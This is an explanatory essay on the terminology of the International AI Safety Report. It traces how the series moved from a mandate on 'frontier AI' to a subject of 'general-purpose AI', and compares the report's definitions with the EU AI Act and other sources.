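# Why the International AI Safety Report uses the term "general-purpose AI"

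## The record of names: from a report on "frontier AI" to the International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report is a series of reviews of the scientific evidence on what advanced artificial intelligence (AI) can do, what risks it poses and how people might manage them. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and Turing Award winner, chairs the work. The series grew out of the AI Safety Summit that the UK government hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. More than 100 experts contributed to the latest edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Like the earlier editions, it makes no policy recommendations.

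The countries at Bletchley agreed to support a report on "frontier AI", which means, roughly, the most capable AI of the day. Every edition since the interim report of May 2024 has instead covered "general-purpose AI", meaning AI models and systems that can perform, or that developers can adapt to perform, a wide variety of tasks. The published documents only partly explain this choice, but they establish who had the authority to make it and when it was made, which shows that the new term did not arrive with the report's present title.

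### The mandate of November 2023

The founding text is the UK Government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), a short statement issued on 2 November. (The "Chair" in its heading is the UK, which chaired the summit; Bengio chairs the report.) The countries represented agreed to support an "international, independent and inclusive" report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. The body of the statement uses "frontier AI" six times and never uses "general-purpose AI". The restriction to frontier AI looks deliberate, because the government promised a "narrowly defined scope" covering the latest research on frontier models and hoped that this focus would complement other work at the United Nations (UN) and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

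The UK Government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a guide that officials wrote for the summit, defines frontier AI as "highly capable general-purpose AI models" that can do many kinds of task and that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Officials used the same definition in the UK Government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper of October 2023, and noted that they had adopted it for the summit. Bengio sat on the panel that reviewed that paper, so he presumably knew the definition before the government announced him as Chair.

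This definition uses "frontier" for the most capable "general-purpose AI models". The term that the writers later took as their subject, "general-purpose AI", was therefore in the mandate from the start. This makes it harder to argue that the two terms belong to rival camps.

The fit is not perfect, because the governments at Bletchley also wanted to include some narrow AI, meaning AI that specialises in one task or a few very similar tasks. The UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) counts "relevant specific narrow AI that could exhibit capabilities that cause harm" as part of the frontier, so long as it too matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The summit guide explains that some narrow AI was included because nobody could be sure how narrow or general the riskiest future systems would be. The discussion paper, however, leaves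 out powerful narrow systems such as AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins. The UK published these differing accounts within about a week of each other.

### Who writes the report and who sets its scope

The UK's science department commissioned Bengio, according to the UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The UK Government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set out the working rules on 1 February 2024. They give the Chair the final decision on the report's scope, the writing group's membership, and the content, including the wording of the final version.

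An Expert Advisory Panel advises the Chair, Yoshua Bengio. Each nation present at Bletchley could nominate one member, as could the UN, and the OECD joined later. Members comment on drafts and meet at least twice for each report. If they cannot agree, the Chair decides, and a member who still disagrees can ask for a footnote or a note in an appendix. The UK government provides the secretariat through what is now the AI Security Institute, and staff from Mila, Bengio's research institute in Quebec, share the work.

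Formally, the UK worded the mandate and Bengio chose the subject. It is less clear how much he relied on the panel. In his foreword to the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio (2024) thanked its members for "initially shaping the report's scope", which suggests they did more than correct the text.

The rules use "advanced AI" throughout, and never "frontier" or "general-purpose". They call for reports to be comprehensive for "the AI systems which are determined to be in scope". That phrase would be odd if everyone still took the subject to be only frontier AI. It suggests, but does not prove, that the scope was still undecided three months after Bletchley.

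Those rules covered only the interim report and the full report of January 2025, and the government planned to review them before any further edition. The arrangement for 2026 looks similar. Bengio and colleagues state that the writing team had full discretion over the content under the Chair's leadership and the panel gave "technical feedback only". But the United States, which had a nominee on the panel for the first two publications, is not on the 2026 list.

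### Two changes on two dates

The UK government announced the first change of name on 1 February 2024, in the release *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*. It had "re-branded" the State of the Science report as the International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety. The release gives no reason for replacing "frontier" with "advanced". Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, apparently saw no great difference between the terms, since she promised the best research on "frontier AI development" in the same release. The headline already used the short name "International AI Safety Report", a year before it became the official title.

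The interim report came out on 17 May 2024, with the title now reading "on the Safety of Advanced AI". The subject changed too, and the 75 expert contributors, including Bengio, restricted "this first publication" to general-purpose AI. The UK Government's announcement the same day, *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight*, described the focus as advanced "general-purpose" AI, with the new term in quotation marks. Bengio left out the quotation marks on his own website, where *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* described the work as a synthesis of evidence on "current and anticipated general-purpose AI systems".

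The report took its present title with the first full edition in January 2025. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) kept the older name, which included the term "advanced AI", as a subtitle. The subject did not change, and in his foreword Bengio called general-purpose AI "the type of AI this report focuses on".

Later that year the team began to publish Key Updates, shorter reports between full editions, because the field was moving too fast for a yearly publication. In the foreword to the first, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, again wrote of risks from general-purpose AI. The press announcements were less consistent in their wording: PR Newswire's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025), dated 15 October, uses "advanced AI" where its *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*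 (2025), dated 25 November, uses "general-purpose AI". The second full edition followed on 3 February 2026, according to the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

| Date | Name | AI that it took as its subject |
|---|---|---|
| 2 November 2023 | "State of the Science" report (planned) | Frontier AI |
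| 1 February 2024 | International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety (planned) | Advanced AI, with the systems in scope still to settle |
| 17 May 2024 | International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI: Interim Report | General-purpose AI |
| 29 January 2025 | International AI Safety Report, with the subtitle "The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI" | General-purpose AI |
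| 15 October 2025 | First Key Update: Capabilities and Risk Implications | General-purpose AI |
| 25 November 2025 | Second Key Update: Technical Safeguards and Risk Management | General-purpose AI |
| 3 February 2026 | International AI Safety Report 2026 | General-purpose AI |

The series had already been about general-purpose AI for eight months when it dropped "advanced AI" from its main title in January 2025 and became the International AI Safety Report. "General-purpose" has not appeared in the title of any edition. On the covers, "advanced" replaced "frontier" and was later dropped without a replacement.

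The 2026 report appears to be the latest in the series as of December 2026. Australian officials still counted two Key Updates when they revised their page on the second, the Australian Government's *Second key update* (2025), on 1 June 2026, but this is thin evidence and doesn't cover the months since. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) says that the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Bengio also co-chairs, released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. That report could be mistaken for a new edition, but the panel is a separate body with a wider remit, ranging from agriculture to child safety.

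### Where "frontier" survived

The older term remained in use. On its web page for the 2025 edition, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the UK Government said that the report summarises the evidence on general-purpose AI. It also recalled that 30 nations had agreed at Bletchley to a report on "the risks and capabilities of frontier AI", and added that the International AI Safety Report "delivers on that mandate". On its page for the interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, the government likewise used frontier AI to describe the report's purpose and general-purpose AI to describe its contents. Officials did not explain the difference on either page, and they seem not to have thought that it needed explaining.

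Ministers also used "frontier AI" inside the report itself. In his foreword to the 2025 edition, Bengio wrote of general-purpose AI. A page or so later, in a joint foreword, ministers Clara Chappaz of France and Peter Kyle of the UK wrote that collective understanding of "frontier AI systems" had improved, and that experts still disagreed about the path ahead for frontier AI.

The reports also use "frontier" when naming other organisations' documents. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) counts at least 12 companies with "Frontier AI Safety Frameworks", which it defines as policies on how a company plans to test, monitor and control its "most capable general-purpose models" before deployment. The definition in effect translates "frontier" into the report's own term, "general-purpose", with "most capable" added. A footnote gives two other names for these documents, one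 of which, "Safety and Security Frameworks", omits "frontier". The word is more prominent in the 2026 report, which now concentrates on risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, but the subject is still general-purpose AI.

In his foreword to the 2026 report, Bengio described the Bletchley mandate as one to produce evidence for decisions about "general-purpose artificial intelligence". The November 2023 statement uses "frontier AI" at every such point. Bengio may simply have been describing old instructions in the vocabulary he now uses, but a reader who starts with the 2026 edition could miss that the term changed.

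### What the names can show about motive

The record is good evidence that "general-purpose AI" first appeared as the report's stated subject between 1 February and 17 May 2024, under rules that gave Bengio the final decision on scope. Ministers and officials kept writing "frontier" long afterwards, which is some evidence against the idea that the UK government pushed the writers to adopt the new term.

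The motive for the change of subject is harder to establish. Panel members may have asked for a broader subject than the summit's, or the writers may have merely taken the noun from the Bletchley definition and dropped the adjective. Either would have produced the same sequence of names. The government's word "re-branded" is of little help, because it describes the change of title in February, and other people changed the subject later. Bengio's thanks to the panel slightly support the first explanation, but he did not specify what its members had asked for. Yi Zeng, China's nominee, wrote in a comment for the May 2024 press release that he was glad to see his "major suggestions" in the report, from the beginning to the final version, but he did not list them.

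## What the definitions include and exclude

The change of subject from "frontier AI" to "general-purpose AI" matters less than the definitions suggest. General-purpose AI is a much wider category, but each edition of the report includes an easily missed sentence that limits its focus to the most capable systems, so in practice the two terms cover nearly the same systems.

### Many tasks, or one ancestor that can do many tasks

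The definition starts from the difference between an AI model and an AI system. A model is the trained program that turns inputs into outputs. A system is a product that combines one or more models with other parts, such as a chat window, a content filter or web access. In the interim report, Bengio gave the ChatGPT app as an example of a system and GPT-4, its "core engine", as the model. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) keep the distinction but now describe ChatGPT as a combination of several models of different sizes.

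A model is general-purpose if it can perform a wide variety of tasks, or if people can adapt it to do so. In the 2025 International AI Safety Report, adapting a model means fine-tuning it (training it further on a much smaller dataset), prompting it in particular ways, or building it into a larger system. This makes the definition broad, since a model can qualify based on what developers could turn it into. A model that works only with text can also qualify, because the definition doesn't require it to handle several kinds of data.

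A system is general-purpose if it is based on a general-purpose model, however specialised its other parts are. In the first Key Update, for example, Bengio and colleagues described systems that combine general-purpose models with specialised programs for checking mathematical proofs. Those systems are general-purpose under this definition even if people use them only for mathematics.

The definition also covers a general model that someone later specialises for one task. Suppose two companies sell software that sorts job applications. One trained its model from scratch on old applications, and the other fine-tuned GPT-4. The two products may do the same work and make the same mistakes, but only the second is general-purpose AI, because it was built on a general model.

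| Edition | What counts as general-purpose | A general model later specialised for one job | Systems in focus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report (May 2024) | A model that can perform, or be adapted to perform, a wide variety of tasks; a system based on such a model | A system based on the specialised model counts | At least as capable as the most advanced of the day, such as GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra |
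| 2025 report | The same test | The specialised model itself still counts, and so does a system based on it | At least as capable as the most advanced of the day, such as GPT-4o, AlphaFold 3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| 2026 report | Models and systems "capable of performing a wide variety of tasks across different contexts" | The scope statement and glossary give no rule | The "most capable" general-purpose AI systems |

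The 2025 wording closed a small gap in the interim report, which left unclear whether a specialised model counted before anyone had built a product around it. The 2026 report doesn't repeat the rule in its scope statement or glossary, but it seems to follow it. It describes Google's Gemini Deep Think as a reasoning system "specialised for mathematical problem-solving", and its glossary defines every reasoning system as a general-purpose AI system.

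Bengio expected trouble with borderline cases. In a note at the end of the interim report, he conceded that the variety of AI makes it hard to define "any subgroup of AI cleanly" and promised more detail in the next report. The 2025 report gave more detail and added a glossary entry for general-purpose AI, which required a wide range of tasks "across various domains". The 2026 entry requires only "a variety of tasks", but it contrasts general-purpose AI with AI specialised for "one specific function or domain". The 2025 entry is stricter than the introduction to the same report, which admits AI that works within a single domain. The 2026 entry is also stricter than its report's scope statement, though that report's first chapter defines the term in almost the same words as the glossary.

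### Narrow AI, AGI and foundation models

The report contrasts general-purpose AI with narrow AI, which does one task or a few very similar ones. The 2025 and 2026 glossaries give ranking search results, classifying animal species and playing chess as examples of narrow tasks. A model that does five moderately different things fits neither term clearly. Bengio added in 2025 that tasks within one domain must be "sufficiently distinct", but he gave no way to measure distinctness.

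Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a similar-sounding term with a much stricter definition. The report uses it for a possible future AI that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. General-purpose AI must handle many kinds of tasks but needs no particular level of skill, so a mediocre model can qualify. In the interim report, Bengio called general-purpose AI "a much weaker concept" than AGI, and in 2025 he noted that several existing models and systems already met the definition of general-purpose AI. The 2026 glossary still describes AGI as "hypothetical".

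The term "foundation model" is much closer in meaning to "general-purpose AI". The interim glossary defined it as a model that is trained on very large amounts of data and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. Since 2025 the glossary has defined it as "a general-purpose AI model" that its developers designed to be adaptable to many later uses. Every foundation model is therefore general-purpose AI, but general-purpose AI is the broader term, if only because it includes whole systems such as ChatGPT.

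*Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review that collects 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI, notes that people often use "foundation model", "generative AI" and "frontier AI" interchangeably. The International AI Safety Report's glossary, by contrast, explains how two of these terms, "foundation model" and "frontier AI", relate to "general-purpose AI".

### The focus on the most capable systems

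Models qualify as general-purpose AI if they can perform many tasks, so the term covers old and weak models as well as new and strong ones. Bengio and colleagues (2026) list both GPT-5 and PaLM-E, a robotics model published in 2023, as examples. If they had given all such models equal attention, their subject would have been far broader than the one governments agreed on at Bletchley.

The report's focus is narrower than its definition of general-purpose AI. In both 2024 and 2025, Bengio wrote that the report focuses on general-purpose AI that is "at least as capable as today's ...". The 2025 edition also includes future systems that might be even more capable. The 2026 edition focuses on "the most capable general-purpose AI systems" and their risks.

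The glossary defines "frontier AI" in almost the same way as the systems the report focuses on. The interim glossary only recorded what the term had meant at Bletchley. The 2025 entry, which the 2026 report kept, retains the Bletchley standard of matching or exceeding the most advanced AI of the day. It adds that, for the report's purposes, readers can think of frontier AI as "particularly capable general-purpose AI". The report could have called the systems in focus "frontier AI" without changing which ones it covered.

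One limit to this match is that a model can stop being "frontier AI" while remaining general-purpose. GPT-4 Turbo was an example of the most advanced AI in May 2024 but was no longer on the list by January 2025, though it could still do as many tasks as before. A finding about "frontier AI" therefore needs a date before readers can tell which models it covers.

The standard is also imprecise. Read literally, "at least as capable as the most advanced" would include only the best system, but the definition is clearly meant to cover a leading group. It gives no score or amount of computing power to determine which systems belong to that group. Its own examples show how hard it would be to set one, because no single scale ranks GPT-4o, which can hold a conversation, against AlphaFold 3, which can predict the structure of a protein complex.

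Finally, a focus on the most advanced AI does not exclude less advanced models. The International AI Safety Report 2026 also discusses distillation, in which developers train a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". It notes that distillation can spread advanced capabilities quickly but cannot by itself advance the state of the art. A distilled model may therefore be less capable than frontier models and still matter for risk. Such a model is clearly included in "general-purpose AI" but arguably not in "frontier AI".

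### A hard case: AlphaFold 3

All three editions of the International AI Safety Report list AlphaFold 3 as general-purpose AI, though many people would call it narrow. It predicts the three-dimensional structures of biological molecules and how they fit together, but it cannot write text or draw pictures. Abramson and colleagues (2024) reported that it makes these predictions accurately for many kinds of molecule within a single deep-learning framework.

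The argument for including models that predict protein structure is that they can do many tasks within one field. Bengio stated in the interim report that AI qualifies if it can do a wide variety of tasks "within specific domains, like structural biology". The 2026 report adds, in a note to its table of examples, that these models are also useful for predicting how proteins interact, finding where small molecules bind, and designing cyclic peptides (short, ring-shaped chains of amino acids).

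By this argument, AlphaFold 2 may also count as general-purpose. Abramson and colleagues recall that soon after it became available, researchers found that simple changes to its input gave surprisingly accurate predictions of protein interactions. Others trained it specifically for that task and got a highly accurate system. This is adaptation in the report's sense. Yet the UK government's October 2023 discussion paper had treated AlphaFold as narrow. The 2026 report limits the category to models that handle "diverse classes of molecules", which may be meant to exclude AlphaFold 2, but the uses it cites are those of protein models.

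The glossaries, however, suggest that AlphaFold 3 is not general-purpose AI. It doesn't work "across various domains", as the 2025 entry requires, unless one splits structural biology into several domains. It fits the 2026 entry even less well, because it looks specialised for one domain. The 2026 glossary also has a separate entry for "AI-enabled biological and chemical tools", described as "specialised AI models" trained on biological or chemical data, which fits AlphaFold 3 well. Nor does AlphaFold 3 qualify under the rule about ancestry, because its developers did not make it by specialising a broader model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, also puts AlphaFold among "specialized" protein models, separate from the protein language models that generate sequences.

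The report counts AlphaFold 3 as general-purpose AI, although a reader with only the glossary would probably conclude that it isn't. The explicit listing should carry more weight than the glossary because it gives a reason for including AlphaFold 3, and a one-sentence definition can't settle every case. The International AI Safety Report 2026 qualifies the listing with the words "In this Report", which suggests that its writers knew they were making a choice.

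### The same model under EU law

The European Union's AI Act uses the same term for a legal purpose. In an April consultation paper, the European Commission (2025) quoted the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can become part of many downstream systems or applications. The word "competently" sets a minimum quality that the International AI Safety Report doesn't require. The Act's definition is also based on what the model can do, while the report also counts what others could adapt it to do.

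The Commission then made this more concrete in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which it published on 18 July. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines gives an indicative criterion with two parts:

- Developers used more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer, to train the model.
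- The model can generate language, as text or audio, or can turn text into images or video.

The draft threshold was ten times lower, at 10²² FLOP, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions. The Commission explains that training a model with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on a large dataset typically takes 10²³ FLOP. The one-billion figure comes from the Act, which, according to RAND's *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk*, treats models of at least that size, trained with a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale, as showing significant generality.

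AlphaFold 3 fails the part about outputs, because it produces molecular structures and not language, images or video. That alone is enough to miss the criterion. It may well fail the part about computing power too. *MegaFold*, a project by Supercomputing System AI Lab to make AlphaFold 3 faster to train, compares the model's size to that of a language model with 560 million parameters, well short of a billion, though size is only indirect evidence of training compute.

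The Commission allows exceptions to its criterion, so a model below the threshold can still qualify if it is general enough, and one above it can be excluded. Weil's *Are you a GPAI model provider*, another law firm's guide, gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP only to transcribe speech. It meets the computing threshold but is not general-purpose, because it does a narrow set of tasks. AlphaFold 3 has a better case because people use it for several tasks, and someone could argue that predicting interactions and finding binding sites are "distinct tasks" in the Act's sense. The guidelines are also not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. Still, AlphaFold 3 is most likely general-purpose AI under the report's definition but not under EU law.

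The Act and the report are closer on the most capable models. The Act has a higher category, general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", for models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced. This is very close to what the report means by "frontier AI", although the report uses "systemic risks" for something else. The Act presumes that a model belongs in the higher category if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The report also says that it concentrates on the most capable general-purpose AI, but it sets no numerical threshold.

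### What the wording can establish

The two definitions' disagreement over AlphaFold 3 is less troubling because they serve different purposes. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* distinguishes definitions that help people build AI, study its effects or regulate it. The report's definition is for study, so a doubtful case requires little more than a note under a table. The Act's definition determines which companies have legal duties, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that neglect them.

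Although a definition is good evidence of which systems a term covers, it is poor evidence of why anyone chose the term, even when the wording seems to suggest a reason. In 2025 Bengio wrote that large generative models allow "flexible generation of output" suited to "a wide range of distinct tasks". The second phrase also occurs in the Act's definition. The writers quote the Act in their glossary under "systemic risks", so they certainly knew it, and they may have consulted it when they refined their definition. But the shared phrase does not appear in the interim report's introduction, where they first defined general-purpose AI, so it is weak evidence of why they had chosen the term by May 2024.

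## The reasons given and the reasons inferred

Bengio's stated reasons for the report's subject explain why he left out narrow AI, but not why he preferred "general-purpose AI" to "frontier AI". They would support either term about equally well.

### The stated reasons

In the introduction to the interim report, Bengio gave three reasons for focusing on advanced general-purpose AI rather than narrow AI: the writers had limited time, general-purpose AI had progressed fastest, and its risks were "less studied and understood". He conceded that narrow AI can do serious harm, for example through biased hiring decisions and car crashes, and he used evidence about it elsewhere in the report. He also left out military uses such as lethal autonomous weapons, because other forums cover them.

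In January 2025 Bengio no longer cited lack of time, but repeated the other two reasons almost word for word. The full edition would have been the obvious place to add narrow AI if lack of time had been the main obstacle, but it did not cover narrow AI. Bengio also wrote that the scope of any future reports was "not yet decided".

None of these reasons counts against "frontier AI". Bengio could have written that he was focusing on frontier AI because progress there was fastest and the risks less understood, and this would have been at least as true, since new capabilities usually appear first in the most advanced systems. A shortage of time would, if anything, have favoured frontier AI, because it is the smaller subject.

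Both introductions distinguish general-purpose AI from narrow AI and from AGI, but not from frontier AI. Bengio said on his website in 2024 that general-purpose AI "has a wide variety of applications", but he did not compare it with frontier AI either. The glossary entry for frontier AI comes closest to a comparison. A contributor may have explained the choice in a talk or an interview.

In 2026 Bengio and colleagues also explained why they focused on emerging risks. They described an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may choose ineffective measures, but those who wait for proof may leave society exposed. They concentrated on the risks that scientists understand least, because the dilemma is worst there. They also quoted the Bletchley Declaration's statement that "particular safety risks arise at the 'frontier' of AI". This is an argument for studying the frontier, but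 they used it to select risks and kept the term "general-purpose AI" for their subject.

### Who shaped the decision

Bengio made the final decision on scope, but his thanks to the Expert Advisory Panel in 2024 suggest that its 32 members discussed it early on. The other people likely to know the reasons are Sören Mindermann, the scientific lead, and Daniel Privitera, the lead writer. Both advised Bengio again while he planned the 2026 edition, which may help explain why the term lasted.

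Accounts of the panel's role in 2026 differ. IISD, a think tank that follows international policy, says the panel "shapes the scope of the report". Bengio and colleagues say it gave only technical feedback, though Bengio's foreword adds that they narrowed the scope "following extensive consultation". Both accounts could be true if panel members gave advice during planning and the writers then decided the scope. Neither account identifies who proposed the term "general-purpose AI" in 2024.

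The next three explanations are inferences from timing, wording and the list of contributors, because Bengio gives none of them in his statements of scope.

### Did the writers want to match EU law?

The European Parliament approved the AI Act, which uses the same term, in March 2024, during the period when the report's subject changed. The EU's nominee on the panel, Juha Heikkilä, was an official at the European Commission's digital policy department, DG Connect. By January 2025 he was at the European AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models under the Act. A shared term would have made the report easier for European officials to use.

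However, Heikkilä was one of 32 members. His seat gave the EU an opportunity to suggest the term, but it is not evidence that he did. The term was also used outside the EU. It was already part of the UK's definition of frontier AI, and South Korea's science minister, Lee Jong-Ho, used it in his foreword to the interim report, though he may simply have followed the draft.

Other writers have acknowledged the Act when they used its vocabulary. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) describes its terms as "very similar" to the Act's, except that they also cover models used for research. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) names the Act as one basis for its definition. When Bengio defined the scope in 2024 and 2025, he did not mention the Act.

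The 2025 and 2026 glossaries mention the EU AI Act only to note that they use "systemic risks" differently. Writers who mainly wanted to match EU law would be unlikely to give one of its central phrases a different meaning. The Act may have made "general-purpose AI" more familiar and convenient, but the evidence that it drove the choice is weak.

### A lasting property in place of a moving line

A model can stop being a frontier model but remain general-purpose, as GPT-4 Turbo did. Jonas Schuett explained in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) that "frontier" is relative to existing capabilities, whereas "general-purpose" emphasises how general a model's capabilities are.

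Generality lasts, so it may be a better basis for a recurring report's scope than frontier status. Models stay in use after better ones overtake them. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers cannot recall an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download. Such a model could leave the frontier within months and still be available to anyone who wanted to misuse it.

*Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) makes a similar argument about regulation. It describes "foundation" and "frontier" as terms with "non-static and contentious definitions" and suggests that "general purpose" may work better. The paper appeared about four months after the interim report, so it is not evidence of what the report's writers were thinking, but it shows that the argument occurred to others in the field.

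The main problem with this explanation is that the report focuses on the most capable systems, and which systems those are also changes over time. The fixed term "general-purpose AI" had a modest practical benefit, because it let the report discuss older or weaker models without leaving its stated subject.

A moving boundary also doesn't rule out a report about frontier AI. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) is about frontier AI but sets no fixed threshold for model size or computing power. What it counts as frontier AI changes with technical progress and even with the tools and permissions that people give a system.

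Some contributors had already thought about the weaknesses of "general-purpose". In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), Rishi Bommasani, Percy Liang and many co-authors considered the name "general-purpose model" but chose "foundation model", explaining that the first captured the range of tasks but not the models' "unfinished character and the need for adaptation". Bommasani later joined the interim report's writing group, and Liang was a senior adviser. The interim definition meets their objection by including models that people can adapt to many tasks, which makes a careless choice of words less likely. But their published objection was about adaptation, so we can't infer from it whether a moving frontier troubled them.

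### Criticism of "frontier AI"

By the time Bengio began work, the term "frontier AI" was already contentious, partly because it was associated with large AI companies. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* attributes the term to an OpenAI white paper of July 2023. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, the same month. In September the UK government renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce.

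The attribution to OpenAI is doubtful, and there is better evidence that the companies adopted the term than that they invented it. Making Science Public (2023), a blog that traced the phrase, quotes the AI risk researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found its first proper definition in a 2023 paper with "a few OpenAI coauthors, but predominantly others". He understood that people had used the phrase earlier.

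Some critics thought the term "frontier model" let companies avoid regulation of products they already sold. Andrew Strait, then associate director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, called it an "undefinable moving-target term" that excluded existing models from governance. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the Forum had defined frontier models as those that "exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced existing models. Read literally, this definition excludes every existing model. The UK definition says "match or exceed", so Strait's point about existing models applies less to the term governments used at Bletchley.

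More than 100 organisations and individuals, including Amnesty International and the Trades Union Congress, also opposed the summit's priorities in an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, published in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023). They objected to speculation about remote risks from "frontier" systems that were "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules".

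Others disliked the frontier metaphor. Schneier on Security published *How the "Frontier" Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* in February 2024, shortly before the report's subject changed. The piece argues that in American history the idea of a frontier gave people "a permission structure for imperialism and exploitation". The subtitle of Helfrich's *The harms of terminology* (2024), a paper in the journal *AI and Ethics*, calls for readers to "reject so-called 'frontier AI'".

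Some critics of the summit later contributed to the report. Civil society participants at Bletchley signed a statement, published in the AI Now Institute's *AI Now joins civil society groups in statement calling for regulation*, which argued that AI was already harming people, whatever "frontier" models might do later. Alondra Nelson, Chinasa Okolo, Deborah Raji and Marietje Schaake signed it as individuals. Six months later, Okolo and Raji were in the interim report's writing group, and Nelson and Schaake were senior advisers. The Ada Lovelace Institute also signed the statement, and the report's secretariat thanked it for feedback on the interim report.

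This is better circumstantial evidence than Heikkilä's seat on the panel, because these contributors had publicly opposed the summit's emphasis before the subject changed. But they criticised the attention to frontier models, not the word "frontier", and the new term did not give them what they wanted. In the open letter, the critics complained about people losing their jobs to an algorithm, unfair profiling for loans, and predictive policing. Much of the software behind these harms is narrow AI, which the International AI Safety Report excludes.

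Bengio's later use of "frontier AI" is also hard to reconcile with a settled dislike of the term. In a February 2026 press release from the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, he spoke of "the rapid evolution of frontier AI on a global scale". The criticism may have encouraged the writers to choose a less contentious name in 2024, but they did not avoid "frontier AI" afterwards.

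### The case for "frontier AI"

People who use the term "frontier AI" usually want to identify systems whose dangers are new and hard to predict, without imposing the same rules on every developer. Markus Anderljung and colleagues took this view in *Frontier AI Regulation*, the 2023 paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh had found. In the passage that Making Science Public quotes, they defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models whose capabilities could be dangerous enough "to pose severe risks to public safety". They argued that such models need separate regulation because "dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly".

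Their definition would have been awkward for the International AI Safety Report, because the writers would have had to judge whether a model could be severely dangerous before deciding whether the report covered it. That was one of the questions governments wanted the report to examine. The Bletchley definition avoids this problem because it compares only capabilities.

The UK government defended its focus on frontier AI as a division of labour. It limited the first summit to misuse and loss of control, which it thought were most likely to arise at the frontier. Infosecurity Magazine quotes its view that other concerns, such as misinformation, were "best addressed by the existing international processes" and by each country's own policies. That defence works only if those other processes are adequate. Lilian Edwards, a professor of technology law at Newcastle University, objected that the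 white paper the government had cited made "no regulatory changes".

Bengio and his co-writers made a similar argument in 2026, when they narrowed their focus partly to complement the UN's scientific panel. They evidently thought it useful to concentrate on the frontier and leave other harms to other bodies, and they could do so without calling their subject "frontier AI".

The term's advantage is clearest in law. California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, defines a frontier model as a foundation model that a developer trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. This threshold is a thousand times the European Commission's indicative threshold for a general-purpose model. A company that used 10²⁴ operations to train a chatbot model would probably have duties under EU law, but its model would not be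 a frontier model in California.

To get this precision, California gave up the relative meaning of "frontier". A model above the threshold will legally remain a frontier model, however outdated it becomes, unless legislators change the number. Without a number, the boundary is uncertain. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) finds no agreed definition of frontier AI. Some people define it by relative capability, others add dangerous capabilities, and some critics dismiss it as hype.

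Even supporters of the term "frontier AI" want to limit its use. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls it "very helpful" for discussing the most advanced models at a given time, but warns that AI governance should not deal only with those models. The Ada Lovelace Institute goes further, arguing that risk depends heavily on where and how people use a system, so systems far behind the frontier can cause unexpected harm in new settings. The same objection applies to the report, which still focuses on the most capable general-purpose AI even though it changed the term.

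The terms "general-purpose AI" and "frontier AI" have coexisted since the interim report appeared. Bengio presented it in May 2024 at the AI Seoul Summit, where companies also agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* gives the commitments' definition of frontier AI, which is almost the same as the Bletchley one. The companies were making promises about their own most powerful products, so they needed a term that excluded most other AI. Bengio was reviewing evidence, some of it about older models, so he had less need for a term that excluded them.

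### Is "general-purpose" too broad?

"General-purpose AI" may be too broad a term to guide action, since it covers chatbots, video generators, robots and predictors of molecular structure. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) makes this objection to the word "AI". It argues that lawmakers need to distinguish between kinds of systems because a chatbot that talks to children and an algorithm that sets prices need different rules. "General-purpose AI" is narrower than "AI", but the objection still applies to some extent, since a rule suited to a chatbot may make no sense for a model that predicts how proteins fold.

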